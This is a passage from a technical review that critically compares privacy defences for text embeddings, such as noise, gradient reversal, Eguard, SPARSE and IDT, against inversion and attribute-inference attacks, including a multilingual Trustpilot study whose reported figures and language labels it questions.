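This makes the classifier depend less on gender, but the loss does not penalise embeddings that reveal it. Plant and colleagues use the method because removing every trace of a private attribute may also remove information the classifier needs. Unlike their description, their printed algorithm shifts the classifier's input along the classifier's own gradient. That would train the classifier to withstand small disturbances but would have nothing to do with gender.

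### CAPE: gradient reversal plus Laplace noise

*CAPE* (Plant, Giuffrida and Gkatzia, 2021) combined gradient reversal with noise. It averaged BERT's output over each review, added Laplace noise in the same way as DPNR, and trained the classifier and the simulated attacker on the noisy embedding. The noise was meant to give general protection, and the gradient reversal to protect one known attribute. *CAPE* set λ to 1 and ε to 0.1, but it has the same sensitivity error as DPNR, so the true ε is 76.8.

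The experiment used British Trustpilot reviews labelled with one of five star ratings and the reviewer's gender (two categories), location (five) and age band (six). The table gives average F1 over four runs.

| Defence | Gender: rating F1 | Gender: attacker F1 | Location: rating F1 | Location: attacker F1 | Age: rating F1 | Age: attacker F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.772 | 0.762 | 0.776 | 0.785 | 0.773 | 0.210 |
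| Gradient reversal | 0.772 | 0.752 | 0.762 | 0.788 | 0.779 | 0.098 |
| Laplace noise | 0.637 | 0.755 | 0.637 | 0.781 | 0.637 | 0.053 |
| CAPE | 0.642 | 0.733 | 0.639 | 0.756 | 0.634 | 0.052 |

Gradient reversal lowered F1 by at most 0.014, while noise lowered it by about 0.135, with or without gradient reversal. The noise probably destroyed everything the classifier had learned. With noise, F1 was 0.6367 in all three experiments, with a standard deviation of 0.0001, as it would be if the classifier gave every review the same rating. That would produce a weighted F1 of about 0.64 if about 75% of the reviews have that rating.

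The table is weak evidence for Plant and colleagues' conclusion that CAPE protects privacy better than either method alone. If the noise erased the rating, it probably erased most traces of gender and location too, so the attacker scores of 0.755 and 0.781 are probably close to what those attackers would get with no information about either. Attackers scored less than 0.01 higher with no defence, which leaves almost no leak to remove. Their lower scores against CAPE, 0.733 and 0.756, may come from training that pushes the attacker towards wrong answers.

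Similarly, the attacker learned little about age even without a defence. Its F1 was 0.210, compared with about 0.167 for guessing at random among six equally common age bands and 0.048 for always naming the same band.

### Eguard: a trained projection

*Mitigating Privacy Risks in LLM Embeddings from Embedding Inversion* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) presents Eguard, which defends against embedding inversion instead of protecting a single private attribute. Eguard leaves the encoder unchanged and passes its output through a second network of 24 transformer layers, which returns a new embedding of the same size.

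One part of the training loss measures performance on the base task. The other estimates the mutual information between the new embedding and the text, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Since an embedding is a list of numbers, Liu and colleagues first use an autoencoder to turn the text into numbers too. They describe training as reducing the mutual information, but their equations maximise it, which is probably a sign error.

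They compared Eguard with DP-Forward's Gaussian noise and with the sentence-level noise of Du and colleagues. The attacker was a GPT-2 model that generates text from an embedding. Its score below is the F1 for the tokens it recovered. SST-2 is the film-review task, and NLI is the task of classifying how two sentences relate.

| Defence | T5, SST-2: accuracy | T5, SST-2: attack F1 | T5, NLI: accuracy | T5, NLI: attack F1 | LLaMA2, SST-2: accuracy | LLaMA2, SST-2: attack F1 |
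|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.3 | 93.9 | 81.4 | 96.5 | 97.1 | 93.9 |
| DP-Forward | 60.7 | 9.4 | 46.9 | 23.2 | 60.8 | 12.2 |
| Sentence noise | 54.6 | 6.8 | 46.7 | 23.2 | 51.9 | 11.9 |
| Eguard | 93.8 | 4.8 | 81.8 | 5.4 | 96.8 | 5.6 |

Eguard does better on both measures in every column. A large advantage is plausible because a film review's sentiment is only one bit of information. A network trained on sentiment labels can keep that bit and scramble the rest, while general-purpose noise affects both.

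The size of the gap is less certain. Liu and colleagues test each kind of noise at only one strength, so the table doesn't show what weaker noise would have achieved. Chen and colleagues' Gaussian noise at λ = 0.05 kept most of the classifier's F1 on SST-2 and removed about three-quarters of their attack's lead. Eguard also has a large extra network trained on the base task, while the encoders under the noise stayed frozen. In the original noise studies, encoders trained with the noise did much better.

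When Liu and colleagues trained Eguard's projection on one encoder's embeddings and used it on another's, both base-task accuracy and protection got worse. Training with the projection also took 1.6 to 3.4 times as long per batch as training without it.

### More noise where the private concept is

*Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* takes a middle route called SPARSE, which uses training to decide where the noise should go. The owner of the data first lists private words, such as names or diseases. SPARSE then works in three steps:

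1. It pairs each sentence that contains a listed word with a copy that lacks it.
2. It learns a mask, a weight from 0 to 1 for each dimension of the embedding. A small classifier must tell the two versions apart from the masked embedding, while a penalty keeps most weights near 0.
3. It draws the same noise as LapMech, then stretches it along the dimensions with high weights and shrinks it along the others. The average squared length of the noise stays the same.

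If a tenth of the dimensions share all the weight equally, each gets about 3.2 times LapMech's noise, and the rest get almost none.

The main test used vec2text to reconstruct text from embeddings made by the encoder GTR-base. Leakage is the percentage of private words that appear in the reconstruction. The base task, STS12, measures the correlation between embedding similarity and human ratings of sentence similarity, multiplied by 100.

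| ε | Leakage: LapMech | Leakage: SPARSE | Similarity score: LapMech | Similarity score: SPARSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.4 | 4.3 | 29.3 | 34.1 |
| 10 | 22.3 | 19.3 | 60.7 | 65.3 |
| 20 | 38.2 | 37.0 | 72.5 | 73.3 |
| 40 | 48.5 | 47.5 | 74.0 | 74.2 |
| No defence | 60.1 | 60.1 | 74.3 | 74.3 |

PurMech's results are almost identical to LapMech's. SPARSE has a clear advantage under strong noise but almost none under weak noise. On clinical notes at ε = 10, it lowered leakage of the patient's sex from 88.4% to 28.5%, compared with 43.4% for LapMech, but the study did not test a base task on those notes. On a second similarity dataset, STS14, SPARSE leaked more than the other two methods from ε = 20 upwards (14.7% against 11.2% for LapMech at ε = 30).

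On STS12, the simpler method of replacing each private word with another of the same kind before encoding gave a similarity score of 64.5, close to SPARSE's 65.3 at ε = 10. This keeps the original words out of the embedding, although an attacker might guess some from context. Under SPARSE, vec2text still recovered 19.3% of the private words.

The stated ε values are doubtful too. LapMech's noise at ε = 10 should make similarities between 768-dimensional embeddings of length 1 nearly random, so a score of 60.7 implies that the noise was much weaker, relative to the embeddings, than the stated ε would give. SPARSE also has almost no formal guarantee in dimensions with a weight of 0, where the exponent in the privacy bound can be 1,000 times LapMech's for the same change in the embedding. This follows from the design, but it means that any private fact the owner forgot to list gets little protection.

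### Changing the text to mislead the attacker

*IDT* (Faustini, Tonni and colleagues, 2025) protects people who don't trust whoever runs the classifier by editing their text before anyone encodes it. It trains one auxiliary model on the private attribute and another on the base task, then scores how much each word contributes to each prediction. Words that matter for the private attribute but not for the base task become candidates for replacement. IDT swaps them for similar words with the same part of speech and keeps the version for which the privacy model makes a wrong prediction with the most confidence.

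In one review, IDT changed "sister" to "wife" and "lovely" to "lush". The attacker's prediction switched from female (probability 0.97) to male (probability 0.99).

Faustini and colleagues compared IDT with several other rewriting methods, including CusText, which replaces words under differential privacy (here with ε = 10). The first three rows show private attributes from Trustpilot, where the base task is sentiment. The last two rows use essays by learners of English, classified by topic, and lines from Shakespeare in old or modern wording, classified by play.

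| Private attribute | Base-task predictions unchanged: IDT | CusText | Attacker accuracy: IDT | CusText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 100.0% | 92.9% | 38.3% | 74.0% |
| Gender | 99.9% | 97.2% | 54.4% | 75.7% |
| Age | 99.5% | 96.4% | 56.1% | 84.4% |
| Native language | 97.2% | 86.6% | 53.6% | 39.2% |
| Old or modern style | 85.3% | 75.0% | 22.5% | 67.9% |

IDT preserved more base-task predictions in every row and misled the attacker more often in all but one. However, these figures overstate IDT's performance. They cover only texts that both target models had originally classified correctly, and IDT's rewrites had already fooled the auxiliary privacy model without changing the auxiliary base-task prediction, so failures at that stage aren't counted. CusText is also at a disadvantage because it aims to hide words in general rather than one chosen attribute.

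Human readers correctly identified the sentiment of IDT's reviews 96.1% of the time, compared with 100% for the originals. They rated the grammar and fluency of IDT's reviews slightly lower, at 3.80 out of 5 compared with 4.16.

### Does the protection survive a new attacker?

The main objection to trained defences is that they are trained against one particular attacker. A different network, or the same one retrained from scratch on defended embeddings, may recover information that the first one didn't. A differential privacy guarantee doesn't depend on the attacker.

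Several results support the objection that a defence trained against one attacker may not stop another. In Maheshwari and colleagues' tests, training against a simulated attacker without adding noise did nothing to hide dialect in tweets from the attack used to measure leakage. Faustini and colleagues tested IDT mainly against an attacker built on RoBERTa, the same architecture as IDT's auxiliary models. When they switched to an attacker based on GPT-2, the share of rewrites that fooled the attacker and left the base-task prediction unchanged fell from 45.4% to 26.2% for gender and from 61.7% to 39.5% for location.

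In SPARSE's results, the share of private words recovered depended heavily on the attacker, even though every attacker trained on the defended embeddings. At ε = 5, vec2text recovered 4.3% of the private words, while a much simpler network that only predicts which words are present recovered 17.6%. On undefended embeddings, the simpler network had done worse than vec2text.

Retraining the attacker is a better test, but a low score can still mislead. Zhan and colleagues froze the classifier and then trained a new attacker. With their strongest defence on blog posts, the attacker correctly predicted which of two age groups the author belonged to only 26.1% of the time, compared with 52.4% without a defence. They count this as a gain in privacy, but reversing the attacker's predictions would make them correct 73.9% of the time, so the defended embeddings may reveal age more clearly than the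 originals did. Alternatively, the attacker may have been trained on altered embeddings that didn't resemble the test set.

However, Song and Raghunathan found in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models* (2020) that a larger penalty during training made authors much harder to identify, whether the attacker had 10 or 50 labelled texts per author. The effect on the base task depended on which attack the model was trained against.

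Liu and colleagues tested Eguard against two attackers who knew about the defence. One trained on a large set of defended embeddings and reached a token F1 of about 6%. The other trained a network to undo the projection and recovered fewer than 8% of tokens. Much of the recovered text consists of common words such as "the".

These are good results, but they don't show that Eguard removes the information. Its projection involves no randomness, so in principle a vector still determines its text unless another text has exactly the same vector. A stronger attacker with more data might learn to recover the text. Random noise does destroy information, and no amount of computing power can recover what was lost from a single noisy embedding.

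The formal guarantee is arguably often too weak to mean much at noise levels a classifier can tolerate, so noise also has to be judged by tests with real attackers. CAPE and FEDERATE combine noise with training against a simulated attacker to try to provide both formal and practical protection. In FEDERATE, the combination leaked less than noise alone, with almost no loss of accuracy.

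## What happened when the same defences were tested in five languages?

Plant and colleagues tested five defences on Trustpilot reviews in English, French, German, Danish and Norwegian, and the defences ranked in roughly the same order in every language. Gradient reversal lowered the rating classifier's F1 by at most 0.025, and replacing words under metric differential privacy lowered it by almost nothing outside English. Laplace noise lowered it by between 0.11 and 0.18. The differences between languages are hard to interpret because the five sets of reviews differ in size, class mix and the encoders used, and much of the Norwegian set is probably Danish.

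### The reviews, the encoders and the settings

Hovy, Johannsen and Søgaard collected the reviews in 2015 from the United Kingdom, the United States, Germany, France and Denmark, which each had more than 250,000 Trustpilot users. Plant and colleagues kept the reviews that came with the author's gender and birth year, then sorted them by the language of the text. They also built a mixed set with equal numbers of texts from each language.

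| Set | Texts | Encoders |
|---|---|---|
| English | 194,607 | BERT, mBERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT, GPT-2, GloVe, Komninos |
| French | 23,100 | FlauBERT, CamemBERT, mBERT, a French GPT-2 |
| German | 28,755 | German BERT, mBERT, an English-German RoBERTa, a German GPT-2 |
| Danish | 371,236 | Danish BERT, mBERT, a Danish RoBERTa |
| Norwegian | 73,154 | NorBERT, mBERT, a Nordic RoBERTa |
| Mixed | 50,000 | mBERT, multilingual RoBERTa, multilingual Universal Sentence Encoder |

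All of these encoders are from BERT's generation or earlier. Komninos, like GloVe, is a table of word vectors.

Alongside the star-rating classifier, three attackers try to predict the reviewer's gender, country and age group (under 36, 36 to 45, or older). Plant and colleagues calculated ages as of 2021, although the reviews date from 2008 to 2015, so someone in the middle group was between about 23 and 39 when writing.

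Laplace noise, alone or as part of CAPE, had a stated ε of 0.1, with the same sensitivity error as before. Word replacement used a metric ε of 20. It has no results for the mixed set because Plant and colleagues found it too complex to place words from several languages in one embedding space.

### What each defence cost

The table gives the rating classifier's F1, averaged over all encoders and runs.

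| Defence | English | French | German | Danish | Norwegian | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.714 | 0.574 | 0.613 | 0.534 | 0.562 | 0.615 |
| Gradient reversal | 0.705 | 0.564 | 0.599 | 0.516 | 0.554 | 0.590 |
| Word replacement | 0.648 | 0.575 | 0.612 | 0.529 | 0.551 | – |
| Laplace noise | 0.600 | 0.411 | 0.468 | 0.416 | 0.441 | 0.440 |
| CAPE | 0.493 | 0.369 | 0.416 | 0.368 | 0.424 | 0.416 |
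| Cross-gradient training | 0.491 | 0.362 | 0.450 | 0.317 | 0.424 | 0.484 |

Plant and colleagues report that Laplace noise and CAPE each lowered F1 by about 20 percentage points. That figure is closer to the average drop with CAPE, 19 points, than to the average drop with noise alone, 14 points.

Cross-gradient training lowered F1 about as much as CAPE did, although it is meant to keep the information that the classifier needs. It may have damaged the network instead of removing only private facts. Under this defence, each English attacker got exactly the same score with all seven encoders, from GloVe to RoBERTa, which suggests that no useful information was left in any of them.

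No language lost the most F1 under every defence. English lost the least to Laplace noise (0.114) and the most to CAPE (0.221). Norwegian lost the least to CAPE (0.138), but its F1 may not have been able to fall any further. Its average F1 is 0.424 under both CAPE and cross-gradient training, and two such different defences would be unlikely to give the same average unless the classifier's predictions no longer depended on the reviews. If 0.424 is the F1 of a classifier that ignores the reviews, Laplace noise left the Norwegian classifier only 0.017 above that level.

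Plant and colleagues conclude that classifiers do better in languages with more resources, and that Danish and Norwegian score below French and German. This pattern holds when no defence is applied, but not when scores are averaged over the table's six rows, where Norwegian averages 0.493 and French 0.476.

Scores for individual encoders are reported only for English without a defence. F1 was 0.685 with ALBERT, 0.681 with each of RoBERTa and GPT-2, 0.670 with BERT, 0.654 with mBERT, 0.624 with GloVe and 0.598 with Komninos. Without matching scores under a defence, we can't tell which encoder's classifier lost the most F1.

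These scores also conflict with the English average of 0.714, which is higher than the best encoder's 0.685. The seven encoders' scores average 0.656. Against that baseline, word replacement lowered English F1 by only 0.008 instead of 0.066, in line with the other languages. However, the score for gradient reversal (0.705) is also higher than any single encoder's, so the averages may come from separate runs, in which case they shouldn't be mixed with the individual scores.

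### Attackers that always give the same answer

The next table shows the gender attacker's F1, averaged over encoders. The last row gives the score that recurs most often under the defences.

| Defence | English | French | German | Danish | Norwegian | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.728 | 0.677 | 0.647 | 0.632 | 0.600 | 0.615 |
| Word replacement | 0.627 | 0.642 | 0.656 | 0.625 | 0.596 | – |
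| Laplace noise | 0.466 | 0.462 | 0.528 | 0.489 | 0.407 | 0.415 |
| CAPE | 0.407 | 0.435 | 0.528 | 0.430 | 0.363 | 0.428 |
| Gradient reversal | 0.376 | 0.406 | 0.532 | 0.430 | 0.407 | 0.412 |
| Cross-gradient training | 0.375 | 0.404 | 0.528 | 0.430 | 0.407 | 0.505 |
| Recurring score | 0.375 | 0.404 | 0.528 | 0.430 | 0.407 | 0.412 |

Many of the gender attacker's scores under a defence are identical. In English, 14 of 31 are exactly 0.375, in French, 9 of 20 are 0.404, and in German, 13 of 20 are 0.528. An attacker that always guessed the more common gender would score 0.375 in English. The same strategy would produce the French and German scores if the more common gender wrote 56.2% and 66.2% of the test reviews, respectively.

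Scores of 0.528 in German and 0.375 in English therefore both mean that the attacker learned nothing. Plant and colleagues report that, averaged over the defences, attackers identified gender better in French and German than in English, and they point to the more gendered grammar of those languages. Much of the gap arises because always giving the same answer scores differently in each language.

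In every language but English, the gender attacker's score with word replacement was close to its score with no defence. This could explain why word replacement lowered the classifier's F1 so little. It may have left most words unchanged at ε = 20, but Plant and colleagues don't report the share.

Gradient reversal looks like the best defence by far, since it made the gender attacker give the same answer every time and hardly affected the ratings. But the test is again weak, because Plant and colleagues describe no second attacker trained on the finished embeddings.

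Coavoux and colleagues did train a new attacker, on reviews from the same five countries but with an older recurrent network. In one test, they added the author's age and gender to the input and checked whether the attacker could recover them from the embedding. On Danish reviews, the new attacker's average accuracy was 71.9% without a defence and 67.5% with gradient reversal, compared with 60.0% for giving the same answer every time. The defence removed about a third of the attacker's advantage and lowered the sentiment classifier's accuracy by 0.2 points. Across the five countries, the classifier lost between 0.1 and 0.8 points. Both studies therefore suggest that gradient reversal reduces classifier performance only slightly in any of these languages, but it probably hides much less than the 2022 scores imply.

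Some age attackers scored far worse than they would have by always guessing the most common group. With Danish BERT and gradient reversal, the attacker's F1 was 0.010. An attacker could get that score by always naming an age group that contains only 7% of the authors, or by getting nearly everyone wrong in a way that reveals more about their ages. In French, even the undefended age attackers averaged 0.411, slightly below the recurring score of 0.419, so there was almost nothing for the defences to hide.

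Country is a useful attack target only in the English and mixed sets. The attacker's F1 was about 0.985 in French and German, 0.996 in Danish and 0.995 in Norwegian, with or without a defence. Always guessing the same country gets these scores when 99% or more of the test reviews come from that country. Plant and colleagues point out that the language of the text already reveals the country in these four languages.

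### The undefended English scores may not be attack scores

Word replacement seems to have hidden gender well only in English, where it lowered the average from 0.728 to 0.627. The undefended score is probably too high.

Without a defence, the English attackers score almost the same on three very different attributes. With BERT, they score 0.737 for gender, 0.749 for country and 0.746 for age, whereas always giving the same answer would score 0.375, 0.649 and 0.449. The mixed set shows the same pattern, with mBERT scores of 0.589, 0.598 and 0.589. The nine undefended attack scores in that set average 0.615, the same as the rating classifier's F1.

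One explanation is that these rows contain rating scores from the three runs, one for each private attribute, entered where the attack scores should be. The match is only approximate for English, where the average is 0.722 and the rating F1 is 0.714. Plant and colleagues don't mention a mix-up, so this remains an inference.

Another of their experiments supports it. Using English reviews and BERT, they varied the attacker's depth from one to five layers and its width from 50 to 500 units. Without a defence, all 20 versions of the attacker scored between 0.646 and 0.685. The version with a single 200-unit layer, as in the main experiment, scored 0.663 rather than the 0.737 reported there. Against a baseline of 0.663, word replacement hid almost no gender information in English either, since the attacker still scored 0.653 with BERT.

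The mix-up would also explain why some defences appear to help the country attacker. Word replacement raised the attacker's F1 in English with all seven encoders, for example from 0.749 to 0.798 with BERT. In the mixed set, Laplace noise raised it from 0.598 to 0.860 with mBERT. Plant and colleagues suggest that noise pushes the clusters of different languages further apart. But noise can't add information about the author's country, and 0.598 is a surprisingly low undefended score for a set where language nearly determines country.

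Plant and colleagues also found that the defences reduced gender attacks more on larger encoders, by about 25% for ALBERT, 30% for BERT, 32% for GPT-2 and 39% for RoBERTa. This finding depends on the same doubtful baselines. The evidence for an effect of size also comes mostly from ALBERT, which has 11 million parameters, because BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa are nearly the same size, at 109, 117 and 125 million.

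### Changing the strength of the noise

Plant and colleagues compared the languages at one noise setting. They tried other settings only on English reviews, with BERT as the encoder and gender as the private attribute. The table gives the attacker's F1 under Laplace noise alone.

| Stated ε | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker F1 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.660 | 0.660 | 0.614 | 0.627 | 0.654 | 0.662 | 0.671 |

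The protection disappears between ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.5. At 0.1 the attacker gives the same answer for every input, and at 0.5 it scores about as well as it does with no defence (0.663). The noise can't explain the dip to 0.614 at ε = 5, because it is weaker there than at 0.5, so scores probably vary by several points from run to run.

All the multilingual noise results therefore come from a setting close to this sudden change. A modest difference in how far apart an encoder places its classes could leave one language exposed to the change while another stays safe from it.

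At least for BERT, the noise was as strong as stated. Adding Laplace noise of scale 10 to 768 coordinates should move an embedding by about 392, and Plant and colleagues measured an average shift of 388 over 10,000 English reviews. Word replacement moved the embeddings by about 6.

Results for four of the other encoders don't fit noise this strong. Under the same stated setting, the gender attacker still scored 0.646 with ALBERT, 0.561 with GPT-2, 0.636 with the French GPT-2 and 0.608 with Danish BERT. For an attacker to be right 65% of the time, the average embeddings for men and women would have to differ by roughly 0.3 on every coordinate, on a scale from 0 to 1. That difference is implausibly large, so the noise in some of these runs was probably weaker, relative to the embeddings, than the stated setting implies. If so, the averages for Laplace noise combine results from very different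 noise levels.

For CAPE, Plant and colleagues varied both ε and λ, the weight given to defeating the attacker. In their plots, the rating classifier's F1 rises as ε grows, while the attacker's score changes little. Setting λ above 1 tends to lower the rating F1, and the drop is severe when ε is large.

They conclude that a hybrid defence can ensure a minimum level of privacy at any ε. But at large ε the noise does almost nothing, so the protection comes from gradient reversal and has the same weakness as before. The results from the 20 attacker designs don't confirm the conclusion either. Against CAPE, 17 of them scored exactly 0.375, and two others scored 0.293 and 0.294, about what an attacker gets by always guessing the less common gender.

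### Is the Norwegian set really Norwegian?

In the sample, 73,154 reviews are labelled as Norwegian, although Norway is not one of its five countries. Norway had about 51,000 Trustpilot users, well below the 250,000 cut-off.

Nearly all of the Norwegian reviews seem to come from Denmark. The country attacker's F1 of 0.995 implies that about 99.7% of the Norwegian test reviews share one country. Denmark supplied 467,392 reviews, and the only other country to supply more than 73,154 was the United Kingdom, with 146,381. If half of the British reviews were in Norwegian, too few would be left to fill the English set. The Danish and Norwegian sets together contain 444,390 reviews, or 95% of Denmark's total. Plant and colleagues write that almost all of the Danish reviews come from Denmark and almost all of the Norwegian ones from Norway, but this can't be true of the Norwegian ones.

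The most likely explanation is that software mistook Danish reviews for Norwegian, though this is an inference and Plant and colleagues don't discuss it. Some Norwegians surely wrote reviews in Denmark, but 73,154 is more than the number of Trustpilot users in Norway, and only about 5% of those users gave their age. Software also seems to have assigned the language labels in the full collection, with some mistakes, since they include 2,191 reviews in Walloon, 1,275 in Esperanto and 121 in Uyghur.

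Software does confuse Danish and Norwegian. In *Discriminating Between Similar Nordic Languages*, Haas and Derczynski (2020) tested a widely used tool, langid.py, on Wikipedia sentences. It labelled about a quarter of the sentences in Bokmål, the main written form of Norwegian, as Danish. But it got most of the Danish sentences right, and for the explanation here to hold, about one Danish review in six would have to be mistaken for Norwegian. Reviews may be harder to classify than Wikipedia sentences. When Haas and Derczynski tested their own classifier on everyday sentences, the ones it got wrong averaged 30 characters, compared with 38 for the whole set.

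Similar results in the two sets wouldn't settle the question, because an encoder would also represent genuine Norwegian much like Danish. *Quantitative Measurement of Language Distance among Closely Related Indo-European Languages* (2026) finds that, among the North Germanic languages, Danish and Norwegian have the closest sentence embeddings, including in mBERT.

If the inference is right, the study covers four languages. The gap in undefended F1 between Danish (0.534) and Norwegian (0.562) would then come mostly from differences between two groups of Danish reviews, perhaps in length or style.

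### What else differs between the sets

The amount of training data can't be the main reason for the order of the five languages by undefended F1. Danish has the lowest score, even though it has 259,866 training reviews, 16 times as many as French (16,170), and more data should help a classifier. More data may also help an attacker.

The encoders also differ between languages. Danish BERT was trained on about 1.6 billion words and NorBERT on about 2 billion, compared with 3.3 billion for the original BERT. Plant and colleagues argue that the French and German encoders are a fair match for the English ones, since CamemBERT, for example, was trained on 138 GB of text and RoBERTa on 160 GB. Only mBERT was used in all five languages, and they report its attack scores by language but not its rating F1. Under word replacement, the gender attacker with mBERT scored 0.635 in English, 0.624 in French,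 0.632 in German, 0.649 in Danish and 0.571 in Norwegian, a much narrower spread than in most comparisons that mix encoders.

The choice of test reviews adds an element of chance. Plant and colleagues picked a random point in each set and used the reviews nearest to it, instead of drawing reviews at random. This makes the test harder because the test reviews resemble one another and differ from the training reviews. It can also change the class mix. Each language supplies a fifth of the mixed set, so no country should account for much more than 40% of it, even if Denmark supplied all the Danish and Norwegian reviews. Yet the country attacker's recurring score of 0.439 in that set implies that one country supplied 59% of the test reviews.

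This makes it hard to establish a floor for the rating task, meaning the F1 a classifier would get by always predicting the most common rating. In Coavoux and colleagues' random samples from the same collection, the most common rating made up 69.2% of French reviews, 70.4% of Danish and 78.6% of German. Always predicting it would give a weighted F1 of 0.566, 0.582 and 0.692. The undefended classifiers of 2022 scored 0.574, 0.534 and 0.613, so the Danish and German ones fell below that floor. Either the test reviews had a more even mix of ratings, or the F1 for ratings isn't weighted. Without a known floor, we can't tell whether losing 0.163 in French and 0.118 in Danish took away the same share of what each classifier had learned.

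### Later work

No independent group is known to have repeated the experiment. Plant and colleagues published a journal version in March 2025. Its abstract again reports that local differential privacy seriously reduces performance and that hybrid or metric methods can lessen the loss.

The most similar later study, *The Model's Language Matters* (2025), compares privacy leaks in English, Spanish, French and Italian. It uses translated medical sentences and the same training settings for every language, which removes some of the differences that complicate the Trustpilot comparison. But it tests attacks that recover or detect a model's training data, and doesn't measure how much a defence lowers F1.

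Språkbanken Text's *ScandiSent* (2024) now provides better Scandinavian data for part of the question. It contains Trustpilot reviews in Swedish, Norwegian, Danish, Finnish and English, labelled by the customer's rating. Researchers could use it to test whether noise lowers F1 more for a Norwegian rating classifier than for a Danish one. It has no added labels for the author's gender or age, so they couldn't test whether noise hides those attributes equally well in both languages.

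## Why might the cost depend on the language?

The most plausible reason is that an encoder places the classes closer together in some languages than in others, so the same noise causes more mistakes. So far there is little evidence of a large effect. Rust and Søgaard (2023), in *Differential Privacy, Linguistic Fairness, and Training Data Influence*, found that a classifier trained with noise kept 64% to 68% of its lead over guessing in each of seven languages, from German to Swahili. But they added the noise during training, not to the embeddings. Tests of noisy embeddings cover only a few Western European languages, and they measure search quality or leakage instead of F1.

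In the formula used earlier for stored embeddings, accuracy under Gaussian noise of strength λ depends on g, the distance between the average embeddings of two classes, and s, the spread within each class. A language could affect accuracy by changing g or s. The table shows the formula's results for three invented languages.

| Language | g | s | No noise | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
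| A | 0.20 | 0.08 | 89.4% | 85.5% | 78.3% |
| B | 0.10 | 0.04 | 89.4% | 78.3% | 67.9% |
| C | 0.15 | 0.08 | 82.6% | 78.7% | 72.1% |

A and B score the same without noise, but B's embeddings occupy half the space, so B loses about twice as many points at λ = 0.1. C starts lower because its classes are closer together, yet it loses slightly fewer points than A. As with ADA-2 and T5, the score without noise is a poor predictor of how many points noise will remove.

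### How much text the encoder has seen

An encoder trained on little text in a language probably separates the classes less well in that language, as in language C. The classifier should then have a lower F1 before a privacy defence is applied, and lose a somewhat larger share of its advantage over guessing afterwards.

Rust and Søgaard's experiment comes closest to testing this. They used XLM-R Base, an encoder pretrained on 100 languages, and fine-tuned it with DP-AdamW, a variant of DP-SGD. The main task was XNLI, a multilingual version of SNLI, in which the classifier judges how two sentences relate. They trained on Bulgarian, Spanish, French, Hindi, Turkish, Vietnamese and Chinese, then tested on seven other languages. The scores are accuracy, and guessing gives 33.3%.

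| Test language | Pretraining text (GiB) | No privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 3 | ε = 1 | Lead over guessing kept at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 278.0 | 69.7 | 57.1 | 50.2 | 36.2 | 65% |
| Thai | 71.7 | 68.5 | 55.7 | 49.5 | 35.7 | 64% |
| German | 66.6 | 70.5 | 58.5 | 51.0 | 37.0 | 68% |
| Greek | 46.9 | 70.1 | 58.1 | 51.5 | 36.5 | 67% |
| Arabic | 28.0 | 67.8 | 56.4 | 50.3 | 37.4 | 67% |
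| Urdu | 6.2 | 65.4 | 53.7 | 48.2 | 35.6 | 64% |
| Swahili | 1.6 | 62.5 | 53.2 | 47.2 | 34.5 | 68% |

The two languages with the least pretraining text have the lowest scores without privacy, as expected, but the amount of text doesn't predict how many points a language loses with privacy. At ε = 8, Swahili lost the fewest points (9.3) and kept as large a share of its lead as German did. Russian, with more than 170 times as much text as Swahili, lost 12.6 points. At ε = 3, every language kept between 46% and 49% of its lead, and at ε = 1 every language lost almost all of it.

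Rust and Søgaard's test scores are a better guide to the loss than their validation scores, because the test sentences are new. The validation sentences are translations of the training sentences, so a classifier trained without noise could reuse memorised answers. The loss looks much larger on the validation sentences, with average accuracy falling from 90.5% without privacy to 55.5% at ε = 8.

The study's second task was part-of-speech tagging, labelling each word as a noun, verb and so on. Average test accuracy over seven languages fell from 82.7% to 80.2% at ε = 8 and to 68.9% at ε = 1.

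| Accuracy on tagging | Arabic | German | Spanish | Hindi | Indonesian | Korean | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 79.7 | 91.2 | 93.2 | 80.2 | 81.3 | 62.9 | 90.2 |
| ε = 8 | 77.6 | 88.3 | 90.2 | 75.6 | 81.2 | 60.9 | 87.4 |
| ε = 1 | 64.6 | 75.1 | 79.0 | 63.3 | 71.9 | 54.2 | 74.0 |

Hindi lost the most at both settings, and it has the least pretraining text of the six languages for which Rust and Søgaard list an amount (they omit Spanish). That fits the prediction, but Russian has the most text and lost almost as much as Hindi at ε = 1. Hindi also scored higher at ε = 8 than at ε = 30 (74.0%), so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

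The experiment's design may also have made the losses more similar across languages. The noise damages a single set of weights that all seven test languages share, and no noise is added to the test sentences themselves. If the classes lie very close together in Swahili, adding noise to a Swahili embedding could still do much more harm than this experiment suggests.

### How well a multilingual encoder separates the classes

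If an encoder gave every sentence and its translation the same embedding, noise would lower F1 by the same amount in every language. Rust and Søgaard similarly argue that identical representations in a trained model imply identical performance. They also claim to prove that such a model, trained on parallel texts, satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0, but no useful model can. At ε = 0, changing one training record has no effect on the distribution of possible models, so changing every record, one at a time, has no effect either, and the model can't have learned anything from its data. Their argument about equal performance doesn't depend on the ε = 0 claim.

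Real multilingual encoders only approximate this ideal. In *Text Embedding Inversion Security for Multilingual Language Models*, Chen, Lent and Bjerva (2024) compared GTR, which they treat as a monolingual English encoder, with the multilingual encoder ME5. They added Gaussian noise of strength λ as a defence. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) traces this defence to Morris and colleagues, who built vec2text.

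The usefulness scores measure search quality, not classification. The metric, NDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top of the first ten results. The English figures average scores over 12 search datasets. The cross-lingual figures average scores over 12 pairings of English, French, German and Spanish, with the query in one language and the documents in another.

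| λ | English search: GTR | English search: ME5 | Cross-lingual search: GTR | Cross-lingual search: ME5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.351 | 0.145 | 0.288 |
| 0.001 | 0.334 | 0.351 | 0.145 | 0.288 |
| 0.01 | 0.328 | 0.329 | 0.138 | 0.254 |
| 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

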